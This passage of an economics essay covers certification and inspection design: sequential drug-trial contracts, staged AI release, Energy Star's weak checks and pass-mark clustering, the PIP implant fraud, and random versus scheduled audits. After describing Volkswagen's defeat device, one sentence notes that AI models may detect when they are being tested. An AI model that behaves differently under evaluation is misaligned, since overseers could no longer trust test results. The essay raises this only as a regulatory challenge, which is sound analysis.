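The company can watch its results and stop when they look best, which would make an ordinary statistical test unreliable. If a company applies a standard two-sided test at the 5% level after each fifth of a trial and stops at the first significant result, a drug with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. With enough repeated tests, a false positive is almost certain.

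The contract avoids this by using an e-process, a running version of the e-value. A useless drug's average score is at most 1, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. The likelihood ratio from the earlier drug example has this property because each new patient leaves a useless drug's score unchanged on average. The company is like a gambler at a fair table, who cannot profit on average by choosing when to leave.

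It follows that, for a useless drug, the chance that the score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, however long the trial runs, a result known as Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the company stops the first time the score reaches 20. The average final score still cannot exceed 1, so the score can reach 20 at most 5% of the time.

### Payment at the end and payment along the way

If the regulator pays only when the contract stops, it can pay the entry cost multiplied by the final score, however much the score rose or fell before then. Chugg and colleagues prove that an end-of-contract reward deters every bluffer exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

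Payment along the way is harder because the regulator cannot take money back when the score falls. If it paid the entry cost multiplied by the highest score so far, there would be no limit to what a company that knew its drug was useless could expect to earn by continuing for long enough. With an entry cost of $10 million, reaching a score of 2 would bring an extra $10 million. A useless drug has up to a one in two chance of doing so, which is worth up to $5 million on average. It has up to a one in four chance of reaching 4, which would bring another $20 million, or up to $5 million more on average. Every further doubling of the score can add another $5 million to the average.

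The regulator can instead fix a list of milestones. It makes a payment r₁ the first time the score reaches a₁, a payment r₂ the first time it reaches a₂, and so on. By Ville's inequality, a useless drug reaches each level with a probability of at most 1 divided by that level, so each payment costs the regulator at most r ÷ a on average. Averages add up even when the events are related, as these are. A bluffer therefore cannot profit if

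r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ entry cost

The regulator can treat the entry cost as a budget to allocate across the milestones. The table shows one way to allocate $10 million. The last column assumes a drug that helps 60% of patients, compared with 50% for a useless one.

| Evidence level | Payment | Useless drug's chance of reaching it | Budget used | Patients a good drug typically needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
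| 5 | $20 million | at most 20% | $4 million | about 80 |
| 20 | $60 million | at most 5% | $3 million | about 150 |
| 100 | $300 million | at most 1% | $3 million | about 230 |

A single payment of $1 billion at level 100 would use the same budget, since $1 billion divided by 100 is $10 million. A company that reaches level 100 would earn $380 million from the three milestones or $1 billion from the single payment. A company that passes level 20 but never reaches level 100 would earn $80 million from the milestones and nothing from the single payment.

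Early payments use more of the budget per dollar because a company with a useless drug is more likely to receive them. The first $20 million uses as much of the budget as $400 million would at level 100. A company that is sure to reach level 20 earns more on average from the milestones only if its chance of going on to reach 100 is below about 11%. A company with a higher chance might still choose the milestones if it needs early revenue to pay for the rest of the trial, as small companies often do.

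An unconditional payment costs the most. If the regulator refunds $5 million after the first stage regardless of the data, the refund uses up half the budget because every bluffer receives it.

For drugs, each payment could be permission to earn a further amount. A company that had earned its first $20 million would have to reach level 20 before it could earn more, so it would gain nothing by delaying the next stage. If the company reached its limit while patients were taking the drug, the regulator might have to let it go on supplying them at cost.

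The guarantee also covers only the outcome that the score measures. If the score measures tumour shrinkage, a company can collect every payment for a drug that shrinks tumours without prolonging life. Milestones therefore help with delay but do not correct for a poor surrogate endpoint.

A company can also influence how fast its score moves by choosing, before each stage, how large an effect to bet on. Patient companies do well by betting on the true effect, but an impatient company may do better by betting on a larger one, because larger bets sometimes reach a milestone sooner. In one simulation by Chugg and colleagues, where the product succeeds 70% of the time and the company discounts its earnings by 10% per round, the best fixed bet is the one that would suit a success rate of about 84%. Betting on a larger effect does not help a bluffer, but it means the regulator should not treat a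 company's bet as an honest forecast.

Unlike the newer contract, the multi-stage licence of Bates and colleagues has the company pay for each stage separately and lets it withdraw or reinvest part of its licence. The multi-stage licence needs a fixed maximum number of stages. The newer contract can run indefinitely, but it treats the company's cost as a single payment at the start.

### Products on probation

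Both contracts rely on the regulator sticking to the rule it announced. Cetemen and Dilmé study a regulator that cannot commit to a rule and decides at each moment whether to approve a firm, reject it or keep it on probation. As described earlier, this regulator's tests must stay weak enough that unsafe firms do not pay to imitate safe ones.

The regulator can look for two sorts of conclusive evidence. A pass-only test sometimes proves that a firm is safe but never proves that it is unsafe, and a fail-only test does the opposite. An unsafe firm will not bother to imitate a safe one as long as

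(pass rate × what it would gain by passing) + (fail rate × what it would lose by failing) ≤ cost of imitation

Suppose approval is worth 100 to an unsafe firm, rejection costs it 50, and imitation costs 30 a year. If the firm expects to be caught soon, it may value its place on probation at −40. Failing would then cost it only 10 more than staying on probation, so the regulator can use a fail-only test that catches unsafe firms at a rate of up to three a year. A pass-only test could produce a pass only about once every five years, because passing would gain the firm 140 relative to staying on probation. If the firm expects a long probation and values it at −10, failing would cost it 40, and the highest safe rate for the fail-only test drops to 0.75 a year.

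Because of this trade-off, the regulator almost always puts all its effort into one type of test. When imitation is costly and probation is cheap, it uses fail-only tests on firms it fairly doubts and pass-only tests on firms it is fairly confident in. Either test gets weaker the longer it runs without a result. Eventually the regulator reaches a level of confidence at which it runs both tests at equal rates until one produces a result.

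Which firms wait longer depends on the type of test. Under pass-only testing, safe firms tend to be approved first, and unsafe firms wait longer. Under fail-only testing, the regulator catches unsafe firms first, and safe firms wait longer for approval.

A firm in the basic model earns nothing while it waits, but under accelerated approval it earns revenue throughout. The maker of a useless drug is therefore happy to wait, and patients and insurers bear much of the cost of delay.

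A regulator that could commit itself in advance would test at a constant rate for as long as necessary. Under one such policy, it would withhold approval until the firm passed, even if the firm had gone so long without a failure that the regulator was nearly certain it was safe. Cetemen and Dilmé doubt that many organisations could keep such a commitment. The FDA's handling of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, shows how hard it can be to stick to a test. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but the FDA granted full approval for patients who could still walk, citing improvements on secondary measures that families considered meaningful.

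### Limited release of AI systems

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents a model in which a developer can first release its AI system to a limited group of users. The regulator then uses what it has learned to allow general release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The UK's financial regulator has run a scheme of this sort, known as a regulatory sandbox, since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators now have one. Pilot programmes for driverless cars work in a similar way.

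An alternative is to let developers release what they like and charge them for any harm that follows. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator expect the same amount of harm, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose general release would earn the developer 100, and the regulator expects it to cause harm of 150 to other people. If the developer expects harm of only 60, it expects to be charged 60 and make a profit of 40, so it releases the system. On the regulator's estimate, society loses 50. The developer will eventually pay for the full harm, but it decides whether to release the system before it knows how much it will owe.

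The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm it expects. This can prevent a harmful general release, since the regulator can set the charge high enough to take all the revenue. It works less well for limiting the size of the initial test. An optimistic developer thinks good news is more likely, so it overvalues testing and wants to include too many people. The right charge would depend on how optimistic the developer is, and a developer that knew this would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

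The size of the test matters because test users can cause harm. Suppose a million people could eventually use a system, a test on 100,000 would reveal its effects for certain, and the chance of revealing them rises with the square root of the number of testers. Suppose also that the expected benefit of the information, per future user, is a tenth of the expected net harm per tester. The paper's formula then gives a test of 25,000 people, with a 50% chance of revealing the effects. A developer that estimated this ratio at 0.15 instead of 0.1 would choose a test of about 56,000.

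Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the size of the test and then decide on general release itself. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. If the expected harm is low enough before any test, the regulator skips the test and allows general release at once. In the model, this approach gives the best possible outcome for society, judged by the regulator's expectations.

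The result depends on withdrawal ending the harm. This is plausible for a system that runs only on the developer's own servers, but not for a model with downloadable weights, because copies remain in use after the developer withdraws it.

It also depends on treating the system as already built. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel to make its system, and the risks of more novel systems were more uncertain. Regulatory approval was not enough, because developers still had reason to build systems that were too risky. That version assumed everyone held the same beliefs, and making developers pay for all the harm they caused solved the problem only if they could afford to pay. For developers with limited liability, the best workable policy combined mandatory testing with liability for harm.

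## Energy labels: a pass mark that raises sales

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than the law allows. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 with computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. It now covers more than 60 kinds of product, from refrigerators to office buildings. Unlike drug approval, the label is not required for sale, so a manufacturer that goes without it loses only the extra revenue it would bring.

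For large appliances, the pass mark is a percentage saving over the federal minimum efficiency standard, which every model on sale must meet. From 2008 to 2014, a full-size refrigerator qualified if it used at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and design. The EPA usually announces a higher pass mark a year in advance, and models that fall short lose the label when the new mark takes effect.

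For most of Energy Star's history, certification cost appliance makers almost nothing, so the participation condition was easy to meet. Makers already had to measure each model's energy use for the legal minimum and for EnergyGuide, a mandatory label that shows estimated running costs. To get the Energy Star label, they only had to send the EPA a list of the models that qualified.

### What the label is worth

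Part of the reward for earning the Energy Star label comes from the government. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with the label or a similar designation, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The 2009 economic stimulus also provided nearly $300 million for state rebates on certified appliances.

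The rest comes from shoppers. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) found that some refrigerator buyers would pay far more for the label than the energy savings were worth, others looked at electricity costs instead, and a third group ignored both. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) estimated that 10% to 20% of buyers, depending on income, relied on the label and would pay between $164 and $430 for it.

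Using sales records from a large US appliance retailer, Houde estimated the label's effect on refrigerator prices in three ways.

| Comparison | Effect on list price | Effect on price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Models that lost the label when the pass mark rose in 2008 | 1.7% to 5.9% | 0.9% to 2.9% |
| Models that lost the label in 2010 because their makers had understated their energy use | 5.7% to 6.5% | 1.4% to 4.1% |
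| Near-identical models with and without the label (difference in markup) | 0.9 to 1.5 points | 1.6 to 2.6 points |

The 2008 estimates are the weakest. Prices of models that lost the label did not drop suddenly, and fell only relative to other models, whose prices were rising as the recession began. When Houde compared them only with models that met the new mark, three of the four estimates for the price paid were too small to distinguish from zero. The 2010 removals surprised manufacturers, which makes them a better test, but those models' EnergyGuide figures got worse at the same time. The price paid also recovered after about 12 weeks.

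Houde concludes that firms capture most of the value of the lower electricity bills through higher markups, but the paper's figures don't seem to support this. The near-identical models differed in electricity use by an average of 80 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $100 over a refrigerator's life. Houde treats $100 as about 1% of the average $1,000 price, but it is 10%, so a markup difference of 1% to 3% would capture only a small part of the savings.

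### Twenty invented products

If nobody checks a manufacturer's figures, a false claim is as likely to pass as a true one. In the terms used earlier, p equals q, so the investment condition fails no matter how much the label is worth.

GAO tested how easy it was to get Energy Star certification with false claims. Its investigators set up four fake companies, with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

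One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said its energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. The programme certified a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar certified product, the programme asked them to confirm the figure and accepted their emailed reply. Two of the fake companies received purchase enquiries from real businesses.

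Only four of the 20 products required independent verification, and the requirement helped only when officials confirmed that the test had taken place. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing body said it had never tested it, and rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. It approved an air cleaner because officials accepted the company's word that it met the safety standard. It gave no answer on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

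GAO showed that false claims could easily get through, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers made them. Manufacturers had reasons to be honest, because they had reputations to protect and a false statement to the government is a crime, although some application forms cited the wrong part of the US legal code. GAO also did not examine the programme's checks on products already in shops.

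### Independent certification and repeat tests

The EPA had published a plan for independent testing in December 2009 and changed the certification process in 2010. Houde describes the result as a hybrid in which some technologies and manufacturers needed third-party certification while others could still submit a list. Manufacturers objected to the extra burden.

The new system also includes surveillance testing. Each year, certification bodies generally have to retest about a tenth of the models they have certified, where possible using units from shops or warehouses. Like surprise factory inspections, this prevents the manufacturer from preparing a special sample.

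Testing a tenth of models each year is a weak deterrent if the only penalty is losing the label. Suppose a manufacturer falsely certifies a model that will be on sale for three years, and the certifier has a 10% chance of testing it at the start of each year. The model has a 27% chance of being caught at some point, but on average the manufacturer keeps 81% of the label's extra revenue, so complying would gain it only the other 19%. Repeat tests therefore need to be combined with an initial test or a larger penalty. After an investigation by the Department of Energy, for example, Haier agreed to repair four freezer models at no cost to customers.

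Competitors also help enforce the rules. In the 2010 case in Houde's study, one manufacturer noticed that rivals had understated their refrigerators' energy use and reported them, and the government took the label off 21 models. Rivals can focus on the models they suspect, so each of their tests is more likely to find a problem than a random test.

None of this helps much if the product can detect the test. GAO noted concerns that appliance makers could use computer controls to distort energy tests, and Volkswagen did something similar with the emissions of its diesel cars. It installed software, known as a defeat device, that used signs such as speed and steering-wheel position to detect when a car was undergoing a laboratory test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen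 oxides. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide before admitting to it in September 2015. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, since a car that passed once would pass every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on roads. Regulators face the same difficulty with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

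### Why products cluster at the pass mark

Houde combined government records of the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most models just met either the legal minimum for efficiency or the Energy Star mark, and few did better. Individual manufacturers generally sold both kinds, so the pattern did not come from some firms specialising in efficient models and others in cheap ones.

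An invented example shows why firms stop at the mark. Suppose buyers will pay $1 for each percentage point of energy saved, plus $40 for the label, and a saving of s% adds 0.05 × s² dollars to the cost of a refrigerator. Without a label, the firm would choose a 10% saving and gain $5 per refrigerator. If the label requires a 20% saving, the firm gains $40 by just meeting the mark. Raising the saving to 25% would cost another $11.25 and bring in only $5 more, so the firm stops at 20%.

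If the pass mark rises to 30%, the firm meets it, because it still gains $25. At 40% it would gain nothing, so it gives up the label and returns to a 10% saving. In this example, the firm invests more as the mark rises to about 38%, and above that its investment drops sharply.

Real manufacturers also followed the pass mark upwards. The EPA raised it for refrigerators from 10% to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008, and the cluster moved each time. In the year the EPA announced a new mark, firms introduced models that met it, and once it took effect, they dropped models that had lost the label. The 2008 change took the label from 1,193 of the 2,752 models in the retailer's data. Over time, fewer models met only the legal minimum. Better technology or competition may explain some of this, but the speed of the response suggests that the pass mark itself mattered.

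The clustering was less precise for dishwashers and clothes washers, whose pass marks combine energy and water use. Houde suggests that an exact target is harder to hit when a design has to satisfy both requirements.

A pass mark can also reduce investment by the most capable firms. Suppose another firm in the example can save energy more cheaply, at a cost of 0.02 × s² dollars. It would choose a 25% saving without the label. If the label leads buyers to stop looking at the exact energy figures, they no longer pay extra for savings above 20%, and the firm cuts its saving to 20%. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, warns that a simple label can crowd out high quality in this way. Energy Star's net effect on energy use therefore depends on how many buyers would read EnergyGuide if Energy Star did not exist.

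Firms may also have a strategic reason not to exceed the pass mark. If they show that a 30% energy saving is affordable, the EPA may make it the next pass mark. Houde raises this possibility but does not test it.

### When a single pass mark works best

If firms stop at the pass mark, publishing exact scores might seem better. Zapechelnyuk's result in favour of pass/fail rules depends on how much firms differ. Xiao restates the conditions:

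- Each firm knows how cheaply it can improve quality, and the certifier does not.
- The certifier wants the highest average quality and cannot pay firms according to their results.
- Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given its grade.
- Firms' abilities cluster around a single peak, and the range is narrow. Even the least able firm would rather match the quality that the most able firm would choose under exact scores than drop out.

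Suppose a product of quality q is worth q dollars to buyers, and a firm of ability a spends q² ÷ (2a) dollars to make it. If the certifier publishes exact scores, each firm chooses a quality equal to its ability. With abilities spread evenly from 50 to 100, average quality is 75. If the certifier instead publishes only whether a product reaches 100, the least able firm would earn $100 and spend $100, so it is just willing to take part, and every firm produces a quality of 100. With this cost formula, the range of abilities is narrow enough for this result if the most able firm is at most twice as able as the least able.

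Exact scores do worse than a pass/fail rule because a firm can save money by accepting a slightly lower score. Under a pass/fail rule, a firm that falls slightly short loses the whole benefit of passing.

A wider range of abilities can make grades better. Suppose 80% of firms have an ability of 30 and the other 20% have an ability of 100.

| Scheme | Quality of less able firms | Quality of able firms | Average quality |
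|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 200 | 0 | 200 | 40 |
| Exact scores | 30 | 100 | 44 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Pass mark of 60, with exact scores above it | 60 | 100 | 68 |
| Two pass marks, 60 and 140 | 60 | 140 | 76 |

The less able firms will accept a pass mark of at most 60, but the able firms could do more. Adding a higher grade at 140 gives them a reason to. They would earn 42 after costs at either grade, so they would choose the lower one if the certifier set the higher one above 140. Xiao finds that two pass marks can be best when firms' abilities form two separate groups. When the distribution of abilities has a single peak and a wide range, the best scheme may be one pass mark, with exact scores published for firms above it.

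The US refrigerator market already has something like two pass marks, the legal minimum and Energy Star. EnergyGuide labels also give exact scores, but these can encourage more efficient designs only if buyers read them.

These results assume that the test is always accurate and that investment reliably improves quality. They also compare only schemes that always give products of the same quality the same grade. Xiao shows that adding randomness can raise average quality when a few firms are far more able than the rest, because it gives less able firms a stronger incentive. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, study a related problem, in which an organisation selects applicants who can invest in improving themselves. Random selection encourages more investment, but they still find that a fixed pass/fail rule is best overall.

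Pass/fail labels may also be common because sellers choose the test. DeMarzo and colleagues find that these labels tend to dominate in that case, so their popularity is not strong evidence that they encourage the most investment.

### Charging for the label

The first Trump administration proposed funding Energy Star through a licensing fee instead of taxes. Houde simulated a fee on each certified refrigerator sold. A $10 fee would lower certified models' market share by 0.7% and raise about $65 million a year, more than the $57.4 million the government spent annually on the whole programme from 2008 to 2011. Buyers would bear most of the cost. A $50 fee would cut the market share by 7%, and more models would meet only the legal minimum for efficiency.

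Unlike the up-front test fees discussed earlier, a fee on each certified sale reduces the reward for passing, which makes investment less attractive.

The programme's management, or at least its structure, is now changing. In September 2026 the Department of Energy and the EPA finalised a transition plan (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*). One supporter was encouraged by the department's record of running a similar partnership with businesses, the Better Buildings Initiative.

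A separate proposal could affect the pass mark itself. In June 2026 the Department of Energy proposed permanently ending what it called costly mandates for home appliances and equipment (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). If the final rule removes the minimum standard for a product that Energy Star covers, the label will need a new baseline for that product, and its manufacturers will have one less legal reason to measure its energy use.

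## Medical devices in Europe: scheduled visits, surprise visits and a stricter standard

To sell a breast implant in the European Union, a company needs a certificate from a certifier, usually a private company, which the law calls a notified body. It does not need a government agency's approval, as a drug maker does in the United States. Governments appoint the certifiers, but each manufacturer picks one from anywhere in the EU and pays its fees. The certificate lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on its product, and it cannot sell the product in the EU without the mark.

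For the riskiest devices, which have included breast implants since 2003, the certifier reviews the design file and audits the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for buying materials, making the product and checking the result). It then returns about once a year for a surveillance audit. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) kept passing these audits while filling implants with unapproved silicone.

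### Six audits after the fraud began

PIP's approved design specified a medical-grade gel from the American company NuSil, which cost about €35 a litre. PIP could make its own gel from industrial silicone oils for about €5 a litre. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the cheaper gel saved about €10 per implant and, by the investigators' estimate, nearly €1.2 million in 2009 alone. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002, though PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police he had been hiding materials from the certifier since the 1990s.

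The certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), by the French health products agency Afssaps, lists six TÜV audits of PIP between November 2003 and January 2010. TÜV found the quality system in order every time. The last audit ended seven weeks before inspectors uncovered the fraud.

TÜV announced its visits ten days ahead. According to Sage and colleagues, workers used the time to clear away the cheap silicone and prepare documents that left it out, and they discussed the visits only by word of mouth. TÜV also did not test the implants. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job under the rules was to verify PIP's procedures.

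An implant with the wrong gel and the right paperwork would therefore pass, however often TÜV repeated the audit.

PIP deleted its purchases of industrial silicone from the computer system but did not invent purchases of NuSil gel. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 silicone implants, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. At an average of 330 millilitres each, those implants needed roughly 6,600 litres of gel. TÜV argued that matching purchases to production would have meant separating this gel from many other materials and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. The court thought that simply asking NuSil about its deliveries would have settled the matter.

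Afssaps provided a weak second check. For most of the 2000s it had between five and nine medical device inspectors for a market of several thousand companies. After visiting PIP in June 2001, it did not go back for nearly nine years, and TÜV did not have to send it the audit reports.

Reports of ruptured implants didn't give a clear warning either. By the end of 2009 doctors had reported ruptures in 0.107% of PIP's silicone implants sold in France, a lower rate than one competitor's 0.121%. But doctors had reported only some of the ruptures they saw. After the scandal broke, they reported another 85 that had happened by 2009, which more than doubled the earlier total of 78.

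### Would a surprise visit have worked?

By late 2009 a surgeon in Marseille had complained repeatedly about ruptures, and Afssaps had learned of photographs of containers of an undeclared material at PIP. Two people from the agency visited in March 2010. They gave PIP five days' notice because they expected to find a manufacturing fault rather than fraud.

The inspectors noticed nothing wrong on the first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling PIP and saw labelled containers through the fence. One of them testified at the trial that the labels had gone by the time they reached the containers a few minutes later, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP's managers said the material had gone into about a thousand samples, but the inspectors had estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant nine kilograms per sample.

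The inspector told the court that he might have missed the fraud without the photographs, and Afssaps doubted that an unannounced visit would have exposed it. But the French appeal judges concluded that a surprise visit would necessarily have led TÜV's auditors to the substitute gel, because staff hid it only when they knew an audit was coming.

The judges probably have the better argument. PIP had to keep tonnes of silicone somewhere on ordinary days, and Afssaps had some reason to play down surprise visits, which it had not made itself. But staff could strip labels in minutes, so a surprise inspector would have had to go straight to the stores and compare the materials with the design file.

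### Holding the certifier liable

PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection. A criminal court in Marseille later convicted Mas and four other executives of fraud and deception, according to ANSM, the successor to Afssaps. PIP had no money to compensate anyone, so many of the women sued TÜV.

The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that the old rules gave a certifier no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017). But the certifier had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. National law decided whether patients could claim damages.

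French and German courts then reached very different results. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, ordered a retrial in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable in a case with 13,456 eligible claimants, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly in records that TÜV's auditors said they had checked. But the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have caught it. The Cour de cassation therefore sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon.

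German courts rejected every claim. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 such decisions.

Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) covers a separate ruling that awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each. If all 13,456 claimants received that much, TÜV would owe about €220 million, a large sum for a certifier. Liability on this scale gives a certifier a strong reason to inspect more carefully, but only if it expects courts to impose it. Before 2010, TÜV had little reason to expect that.

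### The rules since PIP

In April 2017, two months after the EU court's judgment, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation. Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presents it partly as a response to the implant scandal, although work on a revision had begun in 2008. It has applied since May 2021. For devices that need a full audit of the quality system, it sets four main rules:

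- The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once every 12 months.
- It makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years and tests a sample of the products.
- For the riskiest devices, it tests essential materials and, where appropriate, checks that the quantities bought match the number of finished products.
- A certificate lasts no more than five years, after which the certifier must reassess the device before renewing it.

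The materials check would probably have caught PIP in 2004 without a surprise visit. Unannounced visits are now compulsory but need not be frequent. In 2013 the European Commission had recommended at least one every three years.

### Why a known date fails

Suppose a firm saves €1 million a month by cutting corners and loses €20 million if an inspector catches it. If the chance of an inspection in any month is h, cutting corners that month gains the firm €1 million and costs it 20h million on average. The firm has no reason to cheat once

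20h ≥ 1, or h ≥ 5%

A 5% monthly chance means one visit every 20 months on average. The firm faces the same risk every month, including the month after a visit.

Now suppose the regulator makes the same number of visits, one every 20 months, but announces the dates. The firm can cut corners for 19 months, put everything right for the twentieth and keep €19 million. Even with an announced visit every second month, it could cheat half the time, or more if it could prepare as quickly as PIP, which needed only ten days' notice.

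Audits on known dates work better if cheating leaves a record that the firm can't erase. If the auditor can check all 20 months of purchases, the firm loses €20 million if it cheated in any of them. A firm that cheated throughout would save €20 million and lose €20 million, so slightly more frequent audits would deter it (ignoring interest). PIP's purchases of NuSil gel left such a record, but nobody compared them with production.

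The EU requires at least one surprise visit every five years, which works out to a chance of about 1.7% a month. That alone deters a firm only if being caught would cost it at least 60 times what it saves each month by cheating. PIP was saving about €100,000 a month in 2009, so it would have needed to fear losing at least €6 million. By the middle of that year it had €8.5 million of debts and may not have had much left to lose.

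A certifier that treats the minimum as a quota creates another weakness, because a firm that has just had its one surprise visit knows it won't get another until the next five-year period. To keep the chance of a surprise visit constant, the certifier has to choose each date without regard to when it last visited.

### When to use fixed and random visits

Scheduled visits do have a purpose. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that wants firms to keep up their effort and to know how good their products are. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes only occasionally, depending on its effort at the time. An inspection reveals the quality to the public. The model has no fines, but a firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high.

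Effort pays off for the firm only if the resulting quality lasts until the next inspection. With fixed dates, the incentive is therefore weakest just after a visit and grows until the next one. The regulator has to schedule visits close enough together to keep the firm working even just after a visit, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary the rest of the time. Random visits at a constant rate keep the incentive steady, so the regulator needs fewer of them.

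The regulator's need for information, by contrast, favours a fixed date. Just after a visit the regulator knows the firm's quality, so a second visit would tell it almost nothing. It learns more by waiting until it has become unsure again. Fixed reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information and firms have their own reasons to maintain quality, while purely random visits are best if it only wants to keep firms' effort up.

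A regulator that wants both should leave a firm alone for a fixed period after each visit. Varas and colleagues call this period a "holiday". When it ends, the regulator should inspect some firms immediately and put the rest into a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at a constant rate, regardless of how long they have been waiting.

A made-up example shows how a holiday from inspections weakens a firm's incentive to make an effort. Suppose a firm with a perfect reputation earns €1 million a year more than one with the worst reputation, and effort costs €400,000 a year. Events that can change quality happen at an average rate of 0.4 a year, or once every 2.5 years, and the firm discounts future earnings at 10% a year. An inspection that shows high quality instead of low is then worth €1 million ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = €2 million, because the reputation it creates gradually fades. Effort improves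 quality at a rate of 0.4 a year, so it would be worth €800,000 a year if an inspection were imminent. If the visit is t years away, effort is worth less, by a factor of e^(−0.5t), because quality may change again and the reward comes later. The firm keeps making the effort as long as this factor, averaged over the possible dates of the next visit, is at least one half, since effort costs half of €800,000.

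| Holiday after each visit | Share of firms inspected when it ends | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| None (purely random) | – | 24.0 months |
| 6 months | 28% | 23.2 months |
| 12 months | 65% | 20.4 months |
| 16.6 months (purely fixed) | 100% | 16.6 months |

All four policies keep the firm working. A six-month holiday requires only slightly more inspections than purely random visits, while a completely fixed timetable requires 44% more. The regulator has to decide whether better-timed information is worth the extra visits.

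The EU's combination of yearly audits and occasional surprise visits looks like such a mixture, but the model leaves out what went wrong at PIP. In the model, inspections always reveal the truth and firms can't restore quality overnight. A firm that can swap materials in ten days would feel free to cheat during any period when it was guaranteed not to be inspected. Varas and colleagues similarly distinguish restaurants, which can clean up for an announced visit and so usually get random ones, from aircraft, which US rules require operators to check at fixed intervals of flying time.

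### Certifying too often

More inspection isn't always better, even for safety. *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) studies voluntary certificates that firms pay for. If buyers expect good firms to renew their certificates often, a firm that waits looks bad, so every good firm renews often. The fees can use up everything a good reputation earns. Firms in this over-certification trap earn less than they would if certification did not exist.

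Suppose a good reputation is worth €1 million a year, maintaining high quality costs €850,000 a year, and each certificate costs €200,000. If firms renew every five years, certification costs an average of €40,000 a year and a good firm gains €110,000 a year. If they renew every year, the same firm loses €50,000 a year and would do better to stop investing in quality. Making certificates cheaper doesn't solve this problem in the model, because firms respond by renewing more often and spend what they saved.

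An industry standard can end the trap by fixing how long a certificate lasts. If the certificate lasts too long, a firm that has just passed has little reason to keep working. The best rule also stops firms from recertifying early. When certification is cheap, the rule lets firms that fail try again repeatedly. When certification is expensive and quality is easy to improve, the best rule may instead allow more time before the first test and expel firms that fail it.

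In 2014, the main certification board for American medical specialists decided to make them recertify every two to five years instead of every ten. More than 20,000 doctors signed a petition asking the board to reverse the decision.

European device makers are in a somewhat different position because their certificates are compulsory and the law sets the timetable. This protects them from having to compete by renewing more often. But lawmakers can still choose an interval so short that the cost drives good products off the market.

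### Inspectors who decide as they go

Constant-rate inspection requires a regulator to keep visiting firms it believes are fine. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) study a regulator that cannot commit to this and inspects only when it wants to learn something. Such a regulator would not pay to visit a firm if it were sure the firm was working hard, but the firm would not work hard if it were sure that no visit was coming.

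In their model, every inspection is followed by a break from inspections. After a good result, the regulator trusts the firm completely and does not check, and the firm makes no effort. Trust gradually falls until the regulator starts to inspect at random, and the firm begins to make some effort only at that point. If trust starts low, the regulator withholds approval. The relationship may then end for good, or the firm may work at full effort until trust has recovered enough for an inspection, which comes at a predictable time. Communication helps at this stage because a firm can prompt an inspection by reporting an improvement.

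Cheaper inspections can make matters worse here too, because the regulator inspects more. The firm then gains less from the relationship and may stop trying altogether.

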